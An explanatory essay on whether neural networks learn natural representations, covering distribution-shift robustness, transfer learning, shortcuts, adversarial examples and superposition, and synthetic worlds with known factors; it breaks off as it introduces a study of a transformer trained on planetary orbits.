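If accuracy on new data usually follows from accuracy on old data, a model is interesting when it lies above the line. Researchers call its height above the line effective robustness. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, write it as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ and acc₂ are model f's accuracies on the old and new data, and β gives the new accuracy expected of an ordinary ImageNet model with the same old accuracy. An ordinary model that scores 75% on ImageNet loses about 12 points on ImageNet-V2 and ends up at 63%. If another model loses only 6 points from the same start, its effective robustness is 6 points.

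CLIP models were the first to achieve large gains of this kind on ImageNet-V2, after years in which no other technique had. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which trains an image network and a text network together on 400 million captioned pictures so that each picture's vector lies close to its caption's. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing the photograph's vector with those of the class names, so it needs no ImageNet training. It works similarly to the word-embedding classifiers that Sotala cited in 2015, but is much larger. On seven variants of ImageNet, CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on the original dataset and accuracy on the variants by up to 75%.

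The paper then kept CLIP's image features but classified them with a linear classifier trained on ImageNet instead of comparing them with class names. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the variants fell slightly. Accuracy rose noticeably on ImageNet-V2 but fell by 3.8 points on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects against random backgrounds, and by 4.7 points on paintings and other renditions. The features were the same in both cases, so the change in classification method accounts for the difference.

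Fang and colleagues tested which of CLIP's novelties caused its gain in robustness. They found the original Flickr captions for 463,622 ImageNet training images, then trained one model on the images with their captions and another on the images with their class labels. The model trained on captions was no more robust. A method without a language model also matched CLIP's performance when both learned from the same 15 million web images. Training on more images from the same source doesn't raise effective robustness, so the variety of the images was the main cause of the gain. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) likewise classes CLIP models trained only on captioned ImageNet images as not robust.

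*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that CLIP's advantage over standard models generally does not extend beyond natural distribution shifts.

### Large vision models in 2025 and 2026

DINOv3, a network with 7 billion parameters, learns from images without labels or captions. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) froze the network, trained a linear classifier on ImageNet and tested the classifier on several ImageNet variants. They did the same for DINOv3's predecessor, DINOv2, and for SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, which learn from captioned images as CLIP does. The table gives the accuracies in percent.

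| Test images | What is different | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | SigLIP 2 | Perception Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Same source as the classifier's training images | 87.3 | 88.4 | 89.1 | 89.3 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Rebuilt in 2019 | 79.5 | 81.4 | 81.6 | 81.6 |
| ObjectNet | Random backgrounds and viewpoints | 66.4 | 79.0 | 78.6 | 80.2 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 misjudged | 81.7 | 86.9 | 84.6 | 89.0 |
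| ImageNet-R | Art and other renditions | 81.1 | 91.1 | 92.2 | 92.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 65.4 | 71.3 | 71.8 | 71.9 |

All four models lose between 7 and 8 points on ImageNet-V2, compared with almost 11 for the best network of 2019. Extending the 2019 line to DINOv3's 88.4% gives a prediction of about 78% on the new images, but the model scores 81.4%. The comparison is rough because no network in the 2019 experiment scored above 83%, and the line may bend at higher accuracies.

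DINOv3 scores 1.1 points higher than DINOv2 on ImageNet but 12.6 points higher on ObjectNet. Two representations can score almost the same on the original dataset and very differently on another with the same kinds of object. Every model in the table still does much worse on sketches than on photographs.

Such scores also depend on how carefully the readout is trained. Meta released an ImageNet classifier only for the largest DINOv3 model. *CanViT* (2026) trained new linear classifiers for five smaller versions, and all five matched or beat the best accuracies that Siméoni and colleagues reported on a relabelled version of ImageNet.

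The result also depends on which of a model's vectors the readout uses. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and computes a vector for each. *RADIO1D* (2026) applied a nearest-neighbour readout to each of these vectors separately. DINOv3 was more accurate than SigLIP 2 on average, but three of SigLIP 2's vectors stood out as good summaries of the whole image. Testing only a typical patch would therefore underrate SigLIP 2.

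### From ImageNet to new classes

In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) mainly asked whether networks that perform better on ImageNet also have features that are more useful on other datasets. They compared 16 networks on 12 other datasets, which included images of foods, birds, cars, aircraft, textures, and indoor and outdoor scenes. They tested each network by training a linear classifier on its frozen features, by fine-tuning it, and by training it from scratch.

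The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the new datasets was 0.99 with frozen features, 0.96 after fine-tuning, and 0.55 when the networks started from random weights. So networks with higher ImageNet accuracy had more transferable features, at least when they were all trained in the same way.

The result depended on how the networks were trained. When the researchers used published networks trained by others, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and transfer accuracy with frozen features was low and not statistically significant. They traced this to four training settings, including dropout and label smoothing, which trains the network to assign slightly less than full probability to the correct class and spread the rest over all the classes. Together the settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, but their effect on transfer was about as large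 as the difference between the best and worst of the 16 networks.

### Higher accuracy, less transferable features

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) studied this effect systematically in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet eight times with each of nine training objectives. Ordinary softmax cross-entropy gave the lowest accuracy, 77.0%. The others reached 77.2% to 77.9%, and all but one of these gains were statistically significant.

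With frozen features and a linear classifier, the order was nearly reversed. The classifier identified car models with 60.3% accuracy using features from ordinary cross-entropy, but with 36.7% using those from cosine softmax, one of the two best objectives on ImageNet. On food the figures were 74.6% and 62.0%. Pet breeds were a partial exception, since several other objectives did slightly better than cross-entropy there. Nearest-neighbour readouts showed a similar pattern at lower accuracies. On cars, cross-entropy features reached 28.9%, less than half their accuracy with a linear classifier.

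The researchers explain this by how tightly the last layer groups each class. The objectives with higher ImageNet accuracy pulled images of the same class closer together, relative to the distance between classes. In the leopard-and-sofa network, every sofa would end up near (0, 4). The two classes would then be easy to separate, but a later readout would have little information for distinguishing leather sofas from fabric ones. The objectives produced similar earlier layers and differed only in roughly the last third of the network.

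These results show that a network can do better on one test and worse on another. If the networks trained with cosine softmax follow the usual linear relation between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 accuracy, their 0.9-point advantage on ImageNet should become about one point on ImageNet-V2. They would then do slightly better on the new-dataset test but much worse on the transfer test. A representation that ignores every difference within a class suits one set of labels very well, but a natural representation of sofas would presumably distinguish leather from fabric.

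### One frozen network, many tasks

General vision models are designed to avoid this specialisation. A linear classifier trained on DINOv3's frozen features reached 89.8% accuracy on about 10,000 species of plants and animals, compared with 87.0% for Perception Encoder, the best of the models trained on captions. Perception Encoder did better on 12 smaller datasets of scenes, objects and textures, averaging 94.5% to DINOv3's 93.0%.

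The differences were much larger when the task was to find pictures of the same individual object or place. Siméoni and colleagues ranked images by the angle between their representations, without training a readout. On artworks from the Metropolitan Museum, DINOv3 scored 55.4 and Perception Encoder 10.6, on a scale where 100 is perfect. For matching modern street views of Amsterdam to archive photographs, the scores were 56.5 and 23.1. Perception Encoder's features are clearly not arranged for this purpose, but they may still contain much of the necessary information, since a trained linear readout can find information that distances and angles don't reveal.

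DINOv3 was not trained on video, but its features could also be used to track objects through video clips. Given an object's outline in the first frame, a simple procedure copied the outline to the patches with the most similar features in the following frames. This worked better with DINOv3 than with any other model tested. The result is good evidence of transfer because the task was new to DINOv3 and the procedure has no weights that could learn it.

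Other results in the paper are harder to credit to the representation. A system for locating objects in photographs did very well with DINOv3's weights frozen, but its readout was a network with 100 million trained parameters. The strong results on satellite images come from training on satellite data with the same algorithm, so they show that the method transfers but provide little evidence about features learned from ordinary photographs.

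### Shortcuts transfer too

A representation can do well on both tests for reasons that have little to do with the objects in the pictures. Suppose photographers nearly always photograph leopards outdoors and sofas indoors. A unit that responds to indoor light will separate the two classes in the training data and in most other photo collections, and it will even help in a transfer test with new classes, such as lions and lamps. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut when a network relies on it instead of on what the label means. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists textures and backgrounds in images, rare words in text, and rules of thumb in medical data as examples.

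CLIP's training does not rule out shortcuts. A model that has never trained on ImageNet can't learn a quirk found only there, but *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* warns in a footnote that it can still exploit any correlation found in both its own training data and the test data.

An experimenter has to break a correlation on purpose to expose a shortcut that relies on it, as ObjectNet does with random backgrounds. *SpurAudio* (2026) does this for sound, testing whether classifiers can recognise a class in new recordings after learning it from one or five. Accuracy fell when the background noise no longer matched the class, and fell further when the new recordings had backgrounds that had earlier appeared with other classes.

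Training on examples with spurious correlations doesn't necessarily stop models from relying on shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that answer questions about images on increasing shares of such examples. Their accuracy rose on new examples with spurious correlations but fell on ordinary ones. The paper suggests the models may have learned new shortcuts. Predicting where a model will fail is also hard. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods for predicting a model's accuracy on shifted data, and the methods failed on datasets where some groups of images carried a strong spurious correlation.

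A shortcut doesn't always count against the representation, though. Indoor light is a real property of the world, and a unit that tracks it may be natural. If the representation also contains the sofa's shape but the readout ignores it, the error comes from the readout. To test whether the representation contains the shape, an experimenter could freeze the features and train a new readout on pictures where indoor light no longer predicts the object.

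### Few domains are new

The broader a model's training data, the harder it is to find a domain that is new to it. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how the developers of DINOv2 gathered its training images by searching the web for pictures similar to those in existing datasets, which included ImageNet and the training images of Stanford Cars, Oxford Pets and several others. Eight of these datasets are among the 12 that Kornblith and colleagues used as new tasks in 2018. The developers removed near-copies of test images, but Stanford Cars is still hardly a new domain for a model trained on web pictures chosen for their resemblance to it. For DINOv3, the starting datasets are not public, and there is no record that anyone removed near-copies.

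Exact copies of test images in the training data seem to have little effect on CLIP's measured accuracy. Its developers found a median overlap of 2.2% across 35 datasets, which rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. A more serious issue is whether the training data contain similar kinds of images. CLIP reads printed text in images well, and such text is common in its training data. Those data contain almost nothing like the handwritten digits of MNIST, an easy benchmark. In this new domain, CLIP's features and readout together identified 88% of the digits, fewer than a simple linear classifier that works directly on the pixels.

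In 2015, a commenter proposed training a network on English and running it on LaTeX. That experiment now faces the same difficulty. A current language model was almost certainly trained on a lot of LaTeX, so its skill with LaTeX brackets is no evidence that it transferred the concept from English. A fair test would need a model whose training text excluded LaTeX, or a markup language invented after the model was trained.

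### Features that retraining creates

Accuracy after fine-tuning is also weak evidence about the original representation, because fine-tuning may create the features that solve the new task. Kornblith and colleagues compared networks trained with nine objectives and found that transfer accuracy varied greatly when the features were frozen. After fine-tuning, the average accuracies all lay between 85.1% and 86.4%.

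Pretraining may add almost nothing to accuracy on a new dataset. In the 2018 experiments, one network identified car models with 93.3% accuracy after fine-tuning from ImageNet and 92.7% after training from scratch. For aircraft, the figures were 89.0% and 88.8%. High accuracy after fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that features learned from ImageNet carry over to cars and aircraft, since training on the new data alone produced nearly the same result.

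## Experiments with perturbations people cannot see

In the perturbation test, someone deliberately tries to fool the network, whereas the new pictures in the transfer experiments came from people who were not trying to fool one. The tester takes a picture that the network classifies correctly and searches for the most damaging change that is too small for people to notice. The network fails on that picture if any such change makes it misclassify the picture, however well it does on average.

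### A ball around a picture

Researchers usually replace "too small to notice" with a limit on distance. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) give the standard definition in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Let x be the picture, δ the change to its pixels and ε the limit. All the pictures x + δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε form a ball around x. Some studies measure ‖δ‖ by the largest change to any single pixel (the ℓ∞ norm), and others by the square root of the summed squared changes (the ℓ2 norm). A picture in the ball is an adversarial example if the network gives it a different label from x. The definition is meant for changes after which a person would still classify the picture correctly, but the formula doesn't guarantee that.

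This definition is about labels, but the question in the 2015 list was about representations. One could instead require the representation of x + δ to stay within some distance of the representation of x. Suppose an invisible change moves the leopard in the leopard-and-sofa network from (5, 1) to (5, 2). The leopard score falls from 4 to 3, and the label doesn't change. If we multiply the second unit's values by ten and adjust the readout to compensate, the scores stay the same, but the representation now moves from (5, 10) to (5, 20), ten times as far. A limit on movement therefore depends on the choice of coordinates, unlike the test on labels.

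A network that gives (1, 1) for every image passes both versions of the test, because its output never changes. Researchers therefore report robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after an attack.

### How the attacks work

In the 2013 paper that introduced adversarial examples, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change r that would make a network f give a picture x a chosen wrong label l. They minimised ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel value of x + r between 0 and 1. Solving this problem exactly is hard, so they used an approximate search, which succeeded for every picture they tried on every network they studied. They made AlexNet classify a random selection of pictures as ostriches with an average distortion of about 0.0065 per pixel.

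Random noise does far less damage than changes aimed at a particular network. On handwritten digits, such targeted changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1 left the digits hardly readable to people, yet a network still classified about half of them correctly.

Small pixel changes chosen to match a unit's weights can affect its sum far more than random changes of the same size. Suppose a unit has 1,024 incoming weights, each either 0.1 or −0.1, and each pixel may change by 8 of the 255 steps between black and white, or about 0.031. If an attacker raises the pixels with positive weights and lowers the others, every change increases the unit's sum, which rises by 1,024 × 0.1 × 0.031, or about 3.2. If the changes have random signs, most of them cancel, and the sum typically moves by only about 0.1. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave an explanation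 of this kind in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Stevinson and colleagues summarise it as the view that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, so small perturbations accumulate.

A common modern attack, projected gradient descent, applies this idea repeatedly:

1. Compute how the network's error responds to each pixel.
2. Move every pixel by a small fixed step in the direction that increases the error.
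3. If a pixel has moved further than ε from its original value, bring it back to the limit.
4. Repeat, often for 10 to 50 steps.

Adversarial training uses the same attack as a defence. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the average error on the training pictures, whereas adversarial training first changes each picture to produce the largest error the attack can find, then adjusts the weights to reduce the average error on the changed pictures.

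### Measured robustness and the human level

Adversarial training helps a lot, but it hasn't solved even the easiest standard benchmark. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects 186 adversarially trained models, and the newest ones for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, date from 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model had 93.6% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 75.28% under attacks limited to 8 steps per pixel. On ImageNet, 30 models averaged 73.1% on unaltered pictures and 46.7% under attacks limited to 4 steps per pixel.

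Making a network robust also lowers its accuracy. The best ordinary network reaches 99.5% on CIFAR-10. Part of its lead over robust models comes from newer designs, so Bunzel also compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture. The robust models were still less accurate, by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people classify adversarial pictures perfectly. The paper's best CIFAR-10 network had 73.71% robust accuracy, so 2,629 adversarial pictures fooled it. Three members of the research team classified these pictures and then the unaltered originals. They averaged about 64% accuracy on the adversarial versions, a quarter lower than on the originals. If we assume that people would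 correctly classify all 7,371 pictures that the network got right, human accuracy comes to about 90%.

This estimate is rough because it comes from only three researchers. It is also closer to an upper bound than to a true human score under attack, because the attacks targeted a network's weaknesses rather than the researchers' own. But a separate calculation gave a similar figure. Bartoldson and colleagues trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of artificial data, fitted curves to the results, and found that robust accuracy should level off near 90%. Reaching the human level with the methods of the time would have taken about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors then available.

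People made some of their errors because the attack had drawn something visible in the picture, even though its changes were supposed to be imperceptible. Bartoldson and colleagues counted 727 of the 2,629 pictures as invalid, meaning roughly that too few of the raters (the three people and GPT-4) could still find the labelled object. In 39% of the invalid pictures, the network and most of the people made the same mistake, for example because a horse now looked like some other animal. Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%.

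So a small ball in pixel space can contain pictures that belong to another class. A network that changes its answer on those pictures is behaving sensibly, but the benchmark counts the change as an error. Networks and people still differ greatly on the valid pictures, which is the difference the 2015 commenter had in mind.

### Imperceptible to whom

The test uses human eyesight as its standard, but that standard varies. Bartoldson and colleagues review several experiments in which adversarial pictures influenced people, including those by Elsayed and colleagues (2018), Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) and Gaziv and colleagues (2023). Elsayed and colleagues used pictures made to fool ordinary networks, which misled people only when they had little time to look. Gaziv and colleagues used larger ImageNet pictures and changes that researchers often describe as mostly unnoticeable. They found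 that people were easier to trick when the network under attack was adversarially trained. More time to look may not help people with pictures made this way.

Human and machine judgments overlap somewhat even for pictures whose alterations don't change what people see. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports an experiment in which people guessed which label a machine would give to an adversarial image and did much better than chance on most of the images. This doesn't show that the images had fooled anyone, because guessing a machine's answer is a different task from naming the object.

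An "imperceptible" change could be one that people don't notice or one that doesn't affect their judgement. Suppose a change that a hurried person doesn't notice slightly shifts their choice. Under the second meaning, human vision passes the test only because that change is excluded. Under the first, the change is included and human vision fails a little. It would then be odd to treat the test as a strict condition, since most people would call their own representation of a sofa natural. It would make more sense to measure degree, and to compare the network and the person under the same viewing conditions.

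### The same test for text

Some letters can be replaced without a visible change, which is an exception to the 2015 discussion's point that a change to a letter is visible. The Cyrillic letter "а" looks the same as the Latin "a" in most typefaces, but a computer stores it as a different character, so a language model may receive different tokens for a word that looks unchanged. This is the most literal version of the perturbation test for text. It provides little evidence about concepts, however, because a program that converts look-alike letters before they reach the model could remove the problem without changing the model's representation.

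Synonyms and paraphrases fit the purpose of the test better because they are meant to preserve meaning, but "not bad" does not always mean the same as "good".

A third substitute is to move a word's vector a short distance, within a small ball around it, and see whether the output changes. Most points in that ball are not the vector of any word, so nobody could type the input being tested. A model could easily do well on one of these substitutes and badly on another, and a poor result on any of them would need a separate argument before it counted against the naturalness of the representation.

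### Useful features that fail the test

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) challenge the idea that failing the test reveals a defect in what a network has learned. They argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples often exploit real patterns in the data that people don't see.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" considers two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and defines a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, so that it tends to point towards the right class. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has changed each picture in the most harmful permitted way. A useful, non-robust feature is one whose average is positive without the attack but not with it. For example, suppose an attacker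 can lower the averages of two features by 0.5 each. A feature with an average of 0.8 drops to 0.3 and is robustly useful. Another with an average of 0.2 drops to −0.3, so it tends to point towards the wrong class under attack.

An ordinary training objective does not favor robust features. Suppose a picture consists of two numbers. The first has mean 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second has means of 0.05 and −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The first number alone identifies the class 84% of the time, and the second 99.4%. The best classifier using both computes x₁ + 125x₂ and is right 99.6% of the time. For a typical picture (1, 0.05), its score is 7.25. If an attacker lowers the second number by 0.1, the score becomes −5.25 and the label flips, even though the first number has not changed. A classifier that ignored the second number would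 not be affected by this attack, but its accuracy would be more than 15 percentage points lower.

To find out whether real networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks wrong to people:

1. They took each training picture and chose a new class for it, either at random or by a fixed rule that gives all pictures of one class the same new label.
2. They made a small adversarial change so that an ordinary network assigned the picture to the new class.
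3. They labelled the changed picture with the new class. To a person, a dog with a few invisible changes now has the label "cat".
4. They trained a new network on these pictures from scratch and tested it on ordinary test pictures with their correct labels.

If adversarial changes were meaningless noise, the new network should have learned nothing useful about real cats. The table gives the network's accuracy, in percent, on ordinary test pictures. The second column is for a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes.

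| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Adversarial pictures, new class chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Adversarial pictures, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most convincing because, under the fixed rule, everything a person can see in a training picture points to the wrong label. Every picture of a dog, for example, is labeled "cat", so a network that relied on visible features would call real dogs cats. The network trained on these pictures was right 43.7% of the time, so it must have learned mainly from patterns that the adversarial changes had added.

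Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training pictures so that they contained mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. A network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way, without any attacks, had good accuracy and was fairly robust. Vulnerability to attacks therefore depends on the data as well as on the training method.

Ilyas and colleagues' account also explains why attacks transfer between networks. Szegedy and colleagues had found that adversarial digits made for one small network raised another's error to 20.3%, while larger random noise left it at zero. If both networks learn the same fragile patterns from the data, an attack on those patterns will work on both. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five architectures and found that attacks on the original network transferred best to those that learned the most from the mislabelled set.

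Some published replies limit the claim. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer to other networks and can't be used to teach a new network anything useful, so some adversarial examples are bugs. Gabriel Goh pointed out that when the new class is chosen at random, an adversarial change may slightly strengthen visible features of that class, and a network can gain a little test accuracy from this leak. Choosing the new class by a fixed rule guards against the leak, because the visible features then mislead the network. Goh also showed that combining a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one can produce a feature that meets the definition of "useful, non-robust". An attacker would then only need to change the useless part. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows this, but answer that networks trained on such changes could not have generalised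 as theirs did.

The test pictures came from the same source as the training pictures, so the experiment shows only that fragile features generalise within one collection. Some of these features could be traces of how somebody collected, shrank or compressed the photographs. Such a trace would help classify pictures in the CIFAR-10 test set as much as the shape of an ear would, but it would not help with photographs from another source. Repeating the last step of the experiment on a rebuilt test set, such as those used for the dataset test, would help to separate these traces from features of the objects themselves.

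Even so, the result weakens the inference that a network which fails the perturbation test has learned nothing real. Ilyas and colleagues write that a tail or ears are "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature". On their view, adversarial examples are a human phenomenon, because people choose which changes should not matter. Fragile features can therefore count as natural if the word means "true of the world", but not if it means "like the features people use".

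### What adversarial training does to representations

If the perturbation test captures part of what people mean by "natural", training a network to pass it should make its representation look more natural in other ways. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) compared the last layer before the output in ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks.

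They first tried to recover pictures from representations. They took a picture, say of a dog, and adjusted its pixels until its representation was as close as possible to that of an unrelated target picture, say of a ship. With an ordinary network, the result still looked like the dog, even though its representation was almost the same as the ship's. The result looked like the ship when they used an adversarially trained network, and this was also true for targets from classes absent from training.

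People judge the resemblance by eye, but a measurement supports it. Engstrom and colleagues limited how much the pixels could change and recorded how close the representation came to the target. A small change was enough to bring it close in ordinary networks, but adversarially trained networks needed a change much larger than any used in their training. Training on tiny perturbations therefore also affects how a network responds to much larger ones.

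They next adjusted pictures to make a single coordinate of the representation as large as possible. This mostly produced patterns that people can't interpret in ordinary networks, but recognisable objects or parts in adversarially trained ones. In the adversarially trained networks, the same coordinate produced the same concept from different starting pictures, and that concept also appeared in the test pictures that activated the coordinate most. This is encouraging for anyone who inspects single units, but justifying a preference for them over mixtures of units would again require a comparison with random directions.

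Adversarially trained models also seem to learn representations that are more useful for other tasks. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) cites Salman and colleagues (2020) for the finding that these representations transfer better. Since the models usually have lower accuracy on their original task, this is another case, like the training objectives that Kornblith and colleagues compared, in which higher accuracy on the training classes does not bring better transfer to new ones.

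The improvement in looks is somewhat circular. Engstrom and colleagues describe adversarial training as a prior, a preference that the researcher imposes on what the network may learn. They choose perturbations that people ignore, and the network learns to ignore them too, so it is unsurprising that its representation then suits human eyes better. However, they impose this preference only on invisible changes, and the effect extends to whole recognisable objects.

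### Ignoring what people do see

A representation can also fail in the opposite way, by staying nearly the same when the picture changes completely. The dog with the ship's representation shows both failures. It looks almost the same as the original dog but has a very different representation, so the network is too sensitive. The network is also too invariant, because it gives this dog and the ship nearly the same representation even though they look completely different. Engstrom and colleagues mention that Jacobsen and colleagues had already observed similar phenomena.

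Model metamers are different inputs that a network represents in the same way. The name comes from colour science, where metamers are different mixtures of light that look identical to people. Human vision has metamers, and a classifier has to ignore many differences between sofas, so metamers are not a fault in themselves. They are a problem for naturalness when people can see at once that the two pictures show different things.

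The perturbation test only penalises change, so it can't detect this failure and can even reward it. Suppose the ball around a picture of a horse contains a picture that people would call a deer, like some of the invalid pictures in CIFAR-10. A network that labels everything in the ball "horse" gets a perfect score there but is wrong about the deer. A larger ε makes such cases more common, so pushing a network to be constant over ever larger balls must at some point make it worse at detecting differences that people see. Recovering pictures from representations is a useful addition to the test because it checks whether pictures with matching representations also look the same to people.

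### Is superposition to blame?

Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that networks are vulnerable to these perturbations because they store features in superposition, with overlaps that an attacker can exploit. Suppose the reading for spots overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 unrelated features. Switching each of these on by 0.1 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the reading for spots, even in a picture without spots. Ordinary pictures rarely contain so many of these features at once.

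They tested this in small artificial networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units and reconstruct them. As in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the networks stored more features when the features were rarer, and attacks then did more damage. For one type of attack, the correlation between features per unit and vulnerability was about 0.99. The one exception was a dip in vulnerability when the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training made the networks store fewer features.

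Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of ResNet-18 and found that the more robust versions were easier to reconstruct. They took this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other explanation. They acknowledge that the main gap is the lack of a known way to change superposition in a real network and see whether its robustness changes as a result.

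Bereska and colleagues got a different result with another proxy for superposition. They also train a sparse autoencoder, but then compute each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation and count the "effective features" as F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ). Four features with equal shares give F = 4, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6. Their measure of superposition is F divided by the number of units. By this measure, adversarial training sometimes increased superposition while improving robustness. This happened on simple tasks in networks with spare capacity, while F fell on harder tasks or in smaller networks. If the measure is sound, robustness does not always require less superposition.

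Stevinson and colleagues conclude, more modestly, that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but may not be necessary. In an artificial task with as many units as classes, the classes did not overlap, and all 1,000 attacks failed. With fewer units, attacks succeeded and closely matched the directions that the overlaps predicted. The researchers then compressed a vision transformer's last representation into a few units. With two units for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten units the correlation was only 0.16, but some attacks still succeeded, so something other than overlap between the classes must have contributed.

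In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tries to combine this account with the earlier one by proposing that adversarial training makes a network abandon its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and less need for them to overlap. The proposal fits the networks in which the number of features falls, but not those in which Bereska and colleagues saw it rise. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that a formula for attacks that exploit overlaps does not by itself show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

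The two explanations have different consequences for naturalness. If Ilyas and colleagues are right about a network, it relies on patterns that people don't use, and its features differ from ours. If superposition is the cause, each feature may correspond to something familiar, such as spots or edges, and the network fails only because it has packed them too tightly. We can't determine which explanation applies from a failed perturbation test. We also can't use the test to choose between axes. Stevinson and colleagues prove that, in their linear model, rotating all the feature directions leaves the best attack on each picture unchanged, so a network with one unit for spots and a rotated copy with no such unit would fail on the same pictures.

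## Experiments in artificial worlds whose true variables are known

The perturbation experiments are hard to interpret partly because nobody has a list of the true features of photographs. In an artificial world where a program draws every picture from a size, a colour and a position, the experimenter knows which variables produced the data and can compare a learned representation with them. The experimenter also chooses which values appear in training, and so knows what is new to the network. That is harder to know for models trained on much of the web.

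### Sizes and positions outside the trained range

*Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) used four collections of images with known factors such as shape, size, colour and position. A process g turns the list of factors y into an image x = g(y), and the network has to recover y from x. The process is the same in training and testing, so a network that had learned how size affects an image should cope with any size.

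They split each collection in four ways, with about 30% of the images for training and 70% for testing:

- Random: training and test images come from the same range of factors.
- Composition: the test images combine familiar values in new ways. For example, training includes small hearts and large squares, and the test includes large hearts.
- Interpolation: training leaves out some values in the middle of the range.
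- Extrapolation: training leaves out all values above a threshold, such as the largest sizes.

The researchers trained more than 2,000 models with 17 methods. Some methods learned without labels, some learned the factors directly from labels, and some started from networks pretrained on ImageNet. They scored the predictions of each factor with R² = 1 − (mean squared error)/(variance of the factor), so always guessing the average gives 0 and perfect prediction gives 1.

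No method succeeded on all the splits. Scores fell most on the most realistic dataset, which consists of photographs of objects attached to a robotic finger. The methods did fairly well at composition and interpolation on a dataset of simple 3D scenes, but Schott and colleagues suspect that it allows a shortcut. The floor, wall and object are always in about the same place, so a network can read their colours from fixed spots in the image.

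The networks mostly made errors only on the factor with new values. When only the size was new, for instance, they still estimated the position about as well as before, though less consistently. Their estimates of the new factor were closer to the training average than the true values were. If the training objects had an average size of 2, an object of size 6 might get an estimate of 3. On three of the four collections, different networks made similar mistakes. Their estimates correlated with each other at 0.57 or more, but correlated negatively with the true values.

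Some of the methods trained a small readout network on a frozen representation, and the readout might have been the part that failed. Schott and colleagues checked this by giving such a readout the true factors, reordered and with some signs flipped. It scored at least 0.99 on the test images, so the readout could handle new values if the representation did. More disentangled representations also tended to do better (correlation 0.63), but the methods designed for disentanglement still did worse overall than networks trained directly on the labels. Locatello and colleagues' theorem gives no reason to expect the method without labels to find the factors. Some of the other methods have guarantees, but only for the training distribution.

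This is a strict version of the 2015 dataset test because the test images contain only familiar factors. However, the networks are small by current standards, and pretraining seemed to help on the robot photographs.

### From predicting orbits to using Newton's variables

A network could also predict its data almost perfectly without using the variables that generated them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by training a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. In Newtonian mechanics, the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine their next positions. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the transformer had learned to organise orbits by these variables.

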